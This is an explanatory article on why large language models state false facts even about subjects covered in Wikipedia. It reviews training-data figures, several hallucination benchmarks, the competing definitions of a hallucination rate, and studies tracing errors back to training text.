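# Why language models hallucinate even on subjects they were heavily trained on, such as Wikipedia

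## What a hallucination is, and how much Wikipedia a model is trained on

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. They may give a wrong date of birth, cite a book that does not exist or invent a quotation. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Many concern obscure or recent subjects, on which the model had little training data. Others concern facts that Wikipedia states plainly, even though developers have trained language models on Wikipedia for years. These errors are harder to explain because the training text contained the right answer.

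*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking a model which well-known band made its debut at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, who first performed at the Manchester club on 14 August 1991. A model that answers "the Stone Roses" has made a mistake about one of the best-documented bands in Britain, but we can't tell from the wrong name what caused it.

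### From training text to answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. After "Oasis played their first gig at the", it might give "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.6 and "Haçienda", a better-known Manchester club, 0.1, and spread the remainder thinly over the rest of its vocabulary. (These numbers are invented, and they treat each club's name as one token.) A procedure called decoding then chooses one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the token after that. For an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, given a question x, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the probability of the whole answer as a product:

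p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.73. This calculation doesn't account for whether the answer is true, so a false sentence gets a high probability whenever each of its words is likely to follow the words before it.

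The probabilities come from arithmetic on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers set during training. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, which the *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) describes as learning to predict the next token over a vast and varied body of text. At each position in that text, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and counts −log p as the error. If p was 0.01, the error is 4.6; if p was 0.9, it is about 0.1. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the model can later name the Boardwalk, that is because many small adjustments made "Boardwalk" likely in the right place, not because the program stored the article. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents.

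A pretrained model continues documents, and it answers questions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with example answers and then by rewarding some answers over others. Some developers now add stages between pretraining and post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with their training data as well as their weights. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They were then trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, in a stage called midtraining, and then on long documents before post-training began.

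A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from the knowledge stored in its parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the condition as having no access to documents that contain evidence for the answer. An assistant with web search can look the article up, so its mistakes often have other causes, such as misreading the page.

### What counts as a hallucination

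The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, people also used the word for fluent statements that are wrong about the world. In much current work, a hallucination is any false statement.

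Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this. They want to keep "factuality" for correctness about the world and "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with text supplied along with the question (intrinsic). In one of their examples, a model's training data stops in September 2023, and in late 2024 someone asks it about the latest Summer Olympics. It answers Tokyo, in 2021. That is false, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. "Cape Town" would be an extrinsic hallucination, because Cape Town has never hosted the Games. In another example, the model is given a document which claims that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document. "Paris" would then be an intrinsic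 hallucination, despite being true.

Distinguishing outdated answers from hallucinations is useful because they have different remedies. Newer documents correct an outdated answer. Abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or admits that it does not know, prevents a hallucination without adding any knowledge. A single score for "false statements" combines the two problems.

The narrower definition is hard to check because outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. Bang and colleagues also do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a myth repeated on one bad web page in that data would not count. In practice, they write questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models have trained on it. Agnimo and colleagues use the same tests and also treat Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data.

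Liu and colleagues try to unify the older meanings of hallucination by defining it as inaccurate modeling of the world that shows in the output. Under their definition, the tester must specify a reference world W (what is true for the purposes of the task), a view function V (which part of that world the model can consult) and a conflict policy P (which source wins when two disagree). Together these determine a truth function T, which labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is labeled false. In their example, a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

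For a closed-book question, the reference world is the real one, the model can consult none of it while answering, and real facts override whatever the weights contain. A claim labeled "unknown" does not count as a hallucination, so in Liu and colleagues' own example, a model can invent a population for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, without hallucinating. That seems too lenient for a study of made-up facts, so from here on, "hallucination" means a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported, unless a narrower meaning is given for a particular study.

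For facts in Wikipedia, the choice of definition matters less, because the definitions usually classify an answer the same way. If the training text gives Oasis and the model answers the Stone Roses, the answer is both false and inconsistent with the training data. The definitions differ only when the world has changed since the developers took their copy of Wikipedia, the article was wrong, or another page in the training data contradicts it.

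### Wikipedia's share of the training text

Developers rarely publish what they train on. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* notes that reports on leading models often omit the data sources and how heavily each was sampled. Figures are available, however, for three models from different years. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives them for GPT-3, Touvron and colleagues for the largest of the first LLaMA models, and Ettinger and colleagues for Olmo 3. A pass is one complete reading of a source during training.

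| Model | Pretraining text | Wikipedia's share | Passes over Wikipedia | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 | English |
| LLaMA (2023) | 1.4 trillion tokens | 4.5% | 2.45 | 20 languages |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.04% | about 0.7 | English and Simple English, with Wikibooks |

The Olmo 3 developers had 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks and used 2.51 billion, or about 0.7 of a full pass. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the preceding generation, lists 3.7 billion tokens of the same material in a mix of about 3.9 trillion, or roughly 0.1 percent.

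Wikipedia's share fell about 75-fold between GPT-3 and Olmo 3, mostly because the total amount of training text grew twenty-fold while Wikipedia stayed about the same size. The rest of the drop came from a change in how developers sampled their sources. GPT-3's developers deliberately sampled the sources they thought best more often than their size warranted, and accepted a little overfitting as a result. LLaMA was trained about once on most of its text, and two or more times only on Wikipedia and books. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues repeated mathematical web pages rather than Wikipedia, making about four and a half passes over them. They think small sources may have little effect at the scale of pretraining and are better saved for midtraining.

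Three percent of Olmo 3's midtraining text, or 3 billion tokens, is material in which another language model wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages. That is more tokens than Wikipedia itself contributed to pretraining. However, the material was meant to teach reading comprehension, in which the model finds the answer in a passage it is given, and this may not train it to recall the answer from memory.

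The table also leaves out Wikipedia's influence on the rest of the training data. To choose web pages for LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues trained a filter to recognize pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. Facts from Wikipedia also appear all over the web in copies and paraphrases. Developers remove many of the copies. Ettinger and colleagues cut their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by deleting exact duplicates and near-duplicates and trimming long repeated strings. They then added back some repetition, up to seven copies, for the pages that scored highest for quality. A model therefore gets mostly reworded versions of the same fact from the web, and the table doesn't show how many.

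There are no such figures for the newest commercial models. Calderon and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on facts from Wikipedia, call Wikipedia a predominant source of pretraining data and think developers likely favor it, which is a reasonable guess. But if these models' training data resembles Olmo 3's, Wikipedia is not predominant by volume.

### Many articles, few exposures

A model can be trained heavily on Wikipedia as a whole but have only a few exposures to a particular fact. For the Boardwalk question, what matters is the number of exposures to that one fact, meaning its occurrences in the training text, counted again each time the text is repeated. A fact that appears in only one sentence of one article gets one exposure per pass, which comes to two or three for the largest LLaMA model. If the sentence is 30 tokens long, those exposures make up about 75 of the 1.4 trillion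 training tokens, or about one in 19 billion.

Olmo 3 may not have been trained on a given Wikipedia sentence at all. Only 4.24 million of the 6.67 million documents in its Wikipedia and Wikibooks collection contributed to the pretraining mix. The rest, more than a third, were left out unless a copy or paraphrase came in from the web. A model can therefore be trained on Wikipedia without being trained on a particular page, which matters when interpreting tests such as HalluLens. HalluLens classifies wrong answers about Wikipedia as modeling errors rather than gaps in the data. It did not test Olmo 3, however, and other developers may include every article.

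Biographies of Oasis and histories of Manchester's clubs repeat the story of the band's first gig, so a model trained on the web sees it more often than it would from Wikipedia alone. Far fewer documents are likely to mention a fact that Calderon and colleagues took from Wikipedia, that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Researchers call such facts long-tail facts.

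### Where the answer can get lost

The Boardwalk fact can be lost at several points between the training text and the reply. It may appear too few times in the training text for the weights to retain it. Because a limited number of weights must hold an enormous number of facts, they may also retain only a rough version, such as some Manchester band, some club and the early nineties. Or the weights may hold the fact, but the question fails to bring it out. A biography mentions Oasis first and then the Boardwalk, while the question starts with the Boardwalk and asks for the band. Models often do worse when a question reverses the order in the training text, an effect known as the reversal curse.

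A model can also produce a more familiar association instead of the fact. The Stone Roses and Happy Mondays also played the Boardwalk in Manchester, and the Clash played their first gig at another Boardwalk, in Sheffield, when it was still called the Black Swan. "The Clash" is therefore arguably a correct answer to a question that doesn't specify the city, but it is a hallucination if the question specifies Manchester.

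A model that divides its probability among four bands could abstain, but if post-training rewarded right answers and gave no reward for admitting ignorance, it will tend to name one of them. Decoding can then lead to a wrong answer even when the model could have given the right one. If the reply is to be only a band's name and the first token chosen is "The", the model can no longer give the right answer, Oasis, and the most likely continuations are the Stone Roses or the Charlatans. Many recent models also generate text before the final answer, which is called thinking, and this can help or hurt. A list of bands that started out in Manchester clubs may bring up Oasis, or it may contain a mistake that the answer repeats.

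When a model answers a question with the wrong name, the fact may be missing from its weights (an empty shelf) or present but out of reach (a lost key). Calderon and colleagues start from the observation that an ordinary accuracy score cannot distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, they give the model the source text up to the point where the answer appears and let it continue. If it supplies the right name, the fact is encoded and the earlier error was a failure of recall, which means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question that does not repeat the source.

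## How often models are wrong about facts that are in Wikipedia

The error rate on Wikipedia facts depends on the model, the facts tested and how the tester calculates the rate. HalluLens, which Bang and colleagues published in April 2025, is a good place to start, although the models it covers are now old. It reports right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and unlike some later tests, it doesn't select questions because other models failed them. Two of its tasks use Wikipedia pages. PreciseWikiQA has short questions, and LongWiki requires answers of at least a paragraph.

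### Short questions

For PreciseWikiQA, Bang and colleagues began with 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality, less than 1 percent of the English edition. They sorted the pages into ten levels by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a reader following links could reach a page from the rest of Wikipedia. For a page x, it is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other pages y, where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. They used harmonic centrality as a stand-in for how often a page's content appears in training data. World War II and the band Maroon 5, for example, probably come up in many more sources than *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar.

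They then took 500 pages from each level and one random section from each page. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, wrote a question about each section and, in a separate step, answered it from the text. They dropped questions with answers longer than ten words, which left 5,000 short questions with reference answers. Each evaluation uses new questions, so developers cannot train models on them beforehand.

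One question is who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, and another is where the film *Honeyland* ranked among the best foreign films of 2019 in an IndieWire survey of critics. Few pages are likely to repeat that ranking, however prominent the film is, so the ten levels track exposure to the subject better than exposure to the fact.

Thirteen models answered the questions, and the Llama model that had written them acted as grader. Bang and colleagues report three figures for each model:

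- The false refusal rate is the share of all questions that the model declined. They call these refusals false because the answer was supposedly in the training data.
- The hallucination rate is the share of attempted answers that were wrong or that the grader could not verify.
- The correct answer rate is the share of all questions that the model got right.

OpenAI's GPT-4o got 52.59 percent of all the questions right, the highest share of the thirteen models. It declined to answer 4.13 percent and was wrong in 45.15 percent of its attempts. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger relative of the grader, declined 56.77 percent, was wrong in 26.84 percent of its attempts and got 31.62 percent of all the questions right. Small models did far worse, with Qwen2.5-7B wrong in 85 percent of its attempts.

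Most models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, made fewer errors on more central pages. Llama-3.1-405B was wrong in a similar share of its attempts at every level of centrality, but it got more questions right as the pages became more central.

The test has errors of its own. Human annotators checked 250 reference answers and found 97.2 percent correct. The grader was right about 96.67 percent of refusals and 95.56 percent of answers. If the grader misjudges right and wrong answers equally often, a model that answered everything perfectly would still appear to be wrong on about 7 percent of questions. That hardly matters for a model with an error rate of 45 percent, but it could hide differences between models that are wrong only a few percent of the time.

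A bigger assumption is that the models were trained on these pages. Bang and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from September 2023 and suggest that developers substitute a version that matches their own training data. Calderon and colleagues' WikiProfile test depends less on this assumption because it checks whether each model can complete the source text.

### One set of answers, three error rates

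Suppose GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B each face 1,000 of these questions. At the rates above, GPT-4o gets 526 right and 433 wrong and declines 41. Llama-3.1-405B gets 316 right and 116 wrong and declines 568. There are at least three ways to turn these counts into an error rate:

- **Share of all questions.** GPT-4o gives a false answer to 43 percent and Llama to 12 percent. This is how often a user who asks such questions will receive a false answer.
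- **Share of attempts.** GPT-4o is wrong in 433 of 959 attempts, or 45 percent, and Llama in 116 of 432, or 27 percent. This is how far to distrust an answer once the model has given one.
- **Share of questions not answered correctly.** GPT-4o gives a false answer to 433 of the 474 questions it fails to get right, or 91 percent, and Llama to 116 of 684, or 17 percent. This is how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a false one instead of declining.

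Researchers have published figures of all three kinds, and the last two are both called the "hallucination rate". GPT-4o's rate is 45 or 91 percent for the same answers, depending on the definition. The last measure can be especially misleading, because a model that answered 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and guessed wrongly at the other ten would have a rate of 100 percent, while a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Readers therefore need the definition to interpret a published rate, and preferably the share of correct answers too.

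A less cautious model can give more right answers but also more wrong ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B declined 52 percent of the questions, while the later Llama-3.3-70B, which is the same size, declined 20 percent. Per 1,000 questions, the later model gave about 98 more right answers and 223 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Someone who can easily check the reply might prefer the later model.

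Caution helps when a question is about something that doesn't exist. A third HalluLens task uses questions about invented things, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* or a bookstore in Hong Kong. GPT-4o treated them as real 42 percent of the time, averaged over two sets of invented names, while Llama-3.1-405B did so 7 percent of the time.

### Long answers

A paragraph can be partly true, so testers usually score long answers claim by claim. FActScore, an influential early version that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, split model-written biographies into small factual claims and measured precision, the share of claims that were supported. Bang and colleagues point out that it covered only biographies, and that a score based on precision alone rewards a model for writing very little.

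LongWiki extends the method to other subjects. It has 250 prompts, 50 from each of the five most central levels of pages. One is about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. Llama-3.1-405B splits each answer into claims, and a search program finds the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim. The same Llama model then checks whether the passages support the claim. A claim that the passages neither support nor contradict counts as a hallucination.

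To stop models from gaining by being brief, Bang and colleagues also measure recall against a target of 32 supported claims. If an answer makes N claims and S of them have support, then

precision P = S/N, recall R = S/32 (at most 1), and F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62.

GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 71 percent, so 29 percent of its claims were unsupported even on the more central half of these pages. Llama-3.1-405B reached 57 percent, and Mistral-Nemo had the lowest precision, at 38 percent.

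The true share of false claims is probably lower. When annotators checked 500 claims, they agreed with the automatic verdict only 76.8 percent of the time. The search had missed relevant evidence for 15.4 percent of the claims, and another 5 percent could not be checked in Wikipedia. LongWiki is better for ranking models than for estimating how much of a typical paragraph is false.

### Harder questions for newer models

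SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024, quickly became a standard test. Bang and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the questions come from Wikipedia. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found flaws in the set, including wrong answers, questions on which sources disagreed, and 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut it to 1,000 questions, for which established encyclopedias are still the most common sources.

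Their cleaning gives a rough idea of how much apparent model error came from the test itself. After they removed or corrected questions with conflicting sources and allowed a range for numerical answers, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4. For a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, the reference answer is 200. A model answered that she could classify three a minute, or 180 an hour. When the automatic grader marked that answer repeatedly, its verdicts were inconsistent.

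Haas and colleagues then made the test harder again by discarding questions that three leading models had all answered correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score to 55.6, still the best result at the time. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that were correct. Converting it to an error rate requires knowing how often the model declined to answer.

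In FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, a Wikipedia page must support every answer. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started with questions that reflect the interests of many users and chose those on less common topics. One asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). They kept a question only if five models with downloadable weights all failed to answer it correctly without web search. Three people then checked each question and answer, leaving 2,104 questions.

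The table gives results for five models, which Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025. They report the share of questions each model answered correctly and the share it declined to answer, and the other columns are calculated from those. "Wrong" includes a few answers that the grader could not classify.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
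|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 23% | 94% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 42% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 36% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 51% | 20% |

OpenAI's o3 gave slightly more correct answers than its successor, GPT-5. But o3 also answered 41 percent of the questions incorrectly, compared with 31 percent for GPT-5, which declined to answer more often. GPT-5 mini gave the fewest incorrect answers of the five models, but also the fewest correct ones.

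Even Gemini 3 Pro gave a false answer to more than a fifth of these questions, although Wikipedia contained every answer. Five other models had failed these questions, so Gemini 3 Pro would probably do better on a fact picked at random from Wikipedia.

The comparison between companies may also be biased toward Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro came first. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the provisional answers using web search and later graded the results. Cheng and colleagues got the same ranking with a mixed panel of graders from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so favoritism in grading is unlikely to explain Gemini's lead. The choice of questions could still favor Gemini, because a question was unlikely to enter the set unless Gemini 2.5 Pro could find an answer to it.

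### Results from late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents results for the newest models on a closed-book test from the company Artificial Analysis. The questions come from academic and industry sources on 42 topics of economic importance. Some of the answers are surely in Wikipedia, but they don't have to be, so the error rates include errors on facts that a model may have had little chance to learn.

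The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on v1.1 are not comparable with earlier ones. A model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives this definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

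This measure, on which GPT-4o scored 91 percent in the earlier example, leaves out correct answers. People often misread it. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent on the original version. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore wrong on 88 percent of the 46 percent of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40 percent of all the questions. The article describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but no model can be right on 54 percent of questions and wrong on 88 percent of the same questions.

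The definition also explains some odd rankings. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the original version, at 1 percent. A model that small lacks many of the answers, but it presumably declined to answer in almost all of those cases.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero. On the original version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro once led with a net score of 13, and only five models were above zero. By September 2026, less than a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version.

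In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on v1.1, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference means that it gave a false answer to about 12 percent of the questions. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, was therefore about 57 percent, since it did not get 21 percent of the questions right and gave false answers to 12 of those 21.

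Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2 percent, among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly (Voss 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, but Voss treats it as the share of all factual questions on which the model hallucinates. If Carbon got at least 45 percent right, its false answers made up at most 4.2 percent of the other 55 percent, or 2.3 percent of all the questions.

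Artificial Analysis' summary of the results gives no accuracy figure for Carbon, but the net scores show roughly how high it could be. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three places, and the lowest of these scored 64, so Carbon cannot have answered much more than 66 percent of the questions correctly. It gave far fewer false answers than Fable 5.2, but it left about a third or more of the questions without a complete answer.

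## What studies across many tasks show about the source of errors

Error rates don't explain why models get facts wrong. To look for causes, some researchers have compared errors across many tasks, and one group has searched training text for the origin of particular wrong answers.

### An early evaluation of ChatGPT

*A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first broad evaluations of ChatGPT, posted ten weeks after its release at the end of November 2022. It tested ChatGPT on 23 public data sets covering eight kinds of task. On most of them, ChatGPT beat other language models that had no training for the task, and on some it beat models that did. Its accuracy averaged 63.41 percent over ten categories of reasoning, so Bang and colleagues called it an unreliable reasoner.

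They also reported that ChatGPT produced more extrinsic hallucinations from its parametric memory because it had no external knowledge base. "Extrinsic" here probably has its older meaning from summarization research, where it describes content that the supplied text does not support. HalluLens later defined the word differently.

ChatGPT had to rely on its weights because it lacked a knowledge base, but this doesn't explain why the weights would produce a wrong date when the training text gave the right one. Explaining that required comparing the errors with the training text.

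### Nine tasks, fourteen models

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *HALoGEN*. To collect errors, they first wrote 10,923 prompts for nine tasks and gave them to 14 models, which produced about 150,000 responses. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and OLMo, an ancestor of the Olmo 3 models.

For each task, a program splits the response into small units and checks each one. The units are claims in a biography, imported packages in a piece of code, and titles in a list of references. (A package is ready-made code that a program can load by name.) The checker for packages is the public index of Python packages, and for biographies it is FActScore. If a response y contains n units and u of them have no support, then

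f(y) = u/n

and a model's hallucination score is the average of f(y) over all the responses in which it did not decline. A short response counts as much as a long one. If one biography has 4 unsupported claims out of 40 and another has 5 out of 10, the score is 30 percent, although only 18 percent of the claims lack support.

GPT-4's results were:

| Task | What the prompt requests | Prompts answered | Hallucination score |
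|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A summary of a news article | 100% | 3% |
| Code | A Python program that uses packages | 100% | 4% |
| Simplification | A passage in simpler words | 100% | 5% |
| Biographies | The life of a person who has a Wikipedia article | 95% | 13% |
| Counting | How many planets, presidents or other items meet a condition, with a list | 100% | 63% |
| Yes-or-no questions | An answer, followed by reasons | 100% | 86% |
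| References | Scientific references for a false claim | 48% | 33% |
| Impossible lists | More items than exist | 39% | 65% |
| Impossible meetings | An account of a meeting between people whose lives did not overlap | 0.2% | 100% |

The model should decline to answer in the last three tasks. GPT-4 almost always declined to describe the impossible meetings. When it did describe one, the description automatically counted as a hallucination, which explains the 100 percent figure. Other models declined less often. For example, when asked for three planets whose names end in "a", Llama-3-70B listed Alba, Neptuna and Pluta.

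Of these tasks, writing biographies is the closest to recalling Wikipedia facts. GPT-4's biographies contained about 37 claims on average, of which 4.5 were unsupported. GPT-3.5 scored 17 percent, Llama-3-70B 35 percent and OLMo 62 percent.

The score for yes-or-no questions is far worse, at 86 percent, but most of it has little to do with remembering facts. The 1,500 questions come in three equal sets. In one, the model must decide whether a number is prime, and in another, whether a list of twelve flights contains a route between two cities. Only the third set, about US senators and their universities, depends on facts from training text. The correct answer is also the same throughout each set, because every number is prime, no route exists and no senator fits. A program that always answered "no" without giving reasons would be right on 1,000 of the 1,500 questions. Its score would be 33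 percent, lower than that of any of the fourteen models, the best of which scored 39 percent.

Ravichander and colleagues then ranked the models on each task and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Rankings on summarization and simplification were very similar, as one would expect, since in both tasks the model works from a text in the prompt. Rankings on biographies correlated somewhat with those on other tasks, but no single task predicted the rankings on the others well.

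The largest Llama 2 model scored 34 percent on biographies, against 51 percent for each of the two smaller ones. It also declined to write about a third of the biographies, which probably helped its score. On yes-or-no questions the order reversed, with 84 percent for the largest and 57 and 58 percent for the others. If one underlying weakness produced all hallucinations, a model with less of it should do better on every task.

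Some of the disagreement comes from how the tasks work, though. Alpaca, a small early model, invented no packages, but it loaded only 29 in response to 1,085 prompts, so it had few chances to invent one. Its biographies scored 61 percent.

### Three types of error

To find out where the errors came from, Ravichander and colleagues searched large collections of text that developers use for pretraining. They sorted errors into three types:

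- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training text.
- **Type B:** a false statement was in the training text, or a true one that became false outside its context.
- **Type C:** neither was there, and the model overgeneralized from other material.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. For example, a web collection may contain news articles that correctly give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy sites that give it as Kenya.

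**Senators.** Each question in this set names a state and a university and asks whether any senator from that state ever studied there. The true answer is always no. When asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania, Mistral's model Mixtral answered yes and named John Breckinridge. Ravichander and colleagues used Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, to find where the senators had studied, and searched for Wikipedia articles that gave the right university. If they found such an article, they classified the error as Type A. They classified an error as Type B if the senator's name and the wrong university occurred together and at least one document in a sample of ten supported the false claim.

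For the Llama models, the right university was commonly in the training text, so most of these errors are Type A. In those cases, Wikipedia had the answer, but the model still gave a different one.

However, the question is harder than "Where did John Breckinridge study?" A model has to consider all of Kentucky's senators and find that none attended Penn, and the training text can contain every fact needed for that conclusion without stating it. The prompt also requires the model to write "yes" or "no" before naming anyone. A model that starts with "yes" may then name a senator to fit that answer, even if it could have named his real university when asked directly.

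**Packages.** Package names that models tend to invent are a security risk, because an attacker can publish harmful code under them. Ravichander and colleagues collected invented names from eight models and searched for them in the training text. They found 72 percent of Llama-3-70B's names (21 of 29) and counted them as Type B. The share was lower for the other models, including GPT-4 (52 percent) and OLMo (38 percent).

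They read some of the matching documents for five names per model to see how each name was used. Some names referred to a file in someone's own project, which another program cannot load. Others referred to functions within a package, packages that no longer exist, or code in another programming language. In all these cases, the text was accurate and the model used the name in the wrong place.

In some cases the model may not have been wrong. One reason they give for a mismatch is that the package has a different name in the index. For example, their list of hallucinations includes `rest_framework`, which is the correct name for loading a popular package that the index lists as `djangorestframework`. Other entries, such as `my_class` and `your_project_directory`, look like placeholders for the user to replace. The 72 percent therefore includes some false alarms. It is also based on only 29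 names, which, if treated as a random sample, would be compatible with a true share of about 54 to 85 percent.

One task asks models about meetings that could not have happened. Each prompt begins "Tell me about the famous meeting between" and gives two names, for example Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, produced a story in which the comedian Joan Rivers wrote for television in the early 1960s with Irene Stefani, an Italian missionary who had died in 1930, and stayed friends with her until 2014.

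Ravichander and colleagues took 100 such stories from each of three models, OLMo, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. They called an error Type B if both names appeared anywhere in the same document. This rule can overcount, since a document can mention two people without describing a meeting, but they still found few Type B errors. The remaining errors were Type A if the collection gave the dates of birth and death for both people, and otherwise Type C. Type A is a looser category here than it is for the senators, because no sentence in the text denies that Rivers met Stefani. The model would have to infer that from the dates.

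### What the search can establish

Finding a model's error in its training text does not show that the text caused the error. A model might produce `my_class` because thousands of programming tutorials contain it, or because "my" and "class" are likely words at that point in a program. To establish the cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without the matching documents and see whether the error disappeared. Ravichander and colleagues propose such studies as future work.

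The absence of a match can be better evidence. If two people's names never occur in the same document, the model is unlikely to have copied a story about their meeting. The result on impossible meetings is therefore stronger than the one on packages, although the search could still miss an indirect reference.

This method works only if Ravichander and colleagues searched the text the models were trained on. Of the eight models whose invented packages they traced, only OLMo has published training data, a collection called Dolma. For the Llama models, they searched C4, a collection of web pages that Meta had used for the first LLaMA. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they searched OpenWebText, a public imitation of an early OpenAI data set. If a senator's Wikipedia article is in C4, Llama 3 probably trained on it too, because developers all draw on the same web. But a statement's absence from C4 is much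 weaker evidence that it was absent from Llama 3's undisclosed data. The researchers therefore probably counted some of the commercial models' Type A and Type B errors as Type C.

OLMo's results avoid this problem, and they give weaker evidence that bad source text causes the errors. OLMo invented 73 packages, and 45 of them appeared nowhere in Dolma. It also sometimes added outside facts to its summaries of news articles, often a date or other detail about time. Ravichander and colleagues checked ten relevant training documents for each of those additions and found no support for any of them.

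Type A has a different weakness because it needs a comparison with the model's correct answers. Suppose C4 contains the right university for 90 of 100 senators and a model makes mistakes at random. About 90 percent of its mistakes would then be Type A, even though the presence of the right fact had no effect on them. The useful figure would be how much more often C4 contains the right fact when the model answers correctly than when it makes a mistake.

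Even when an error is clearly Type A, most of the possible causes remain, from too few exposures to the fact in training to a habit of guessing learned in post-training. Searching the training text cannot show whether the model lacks a fact or has stored it but cannot recall it. Calderon and colleagues' test can distinguish the two by having the model continue the source text.

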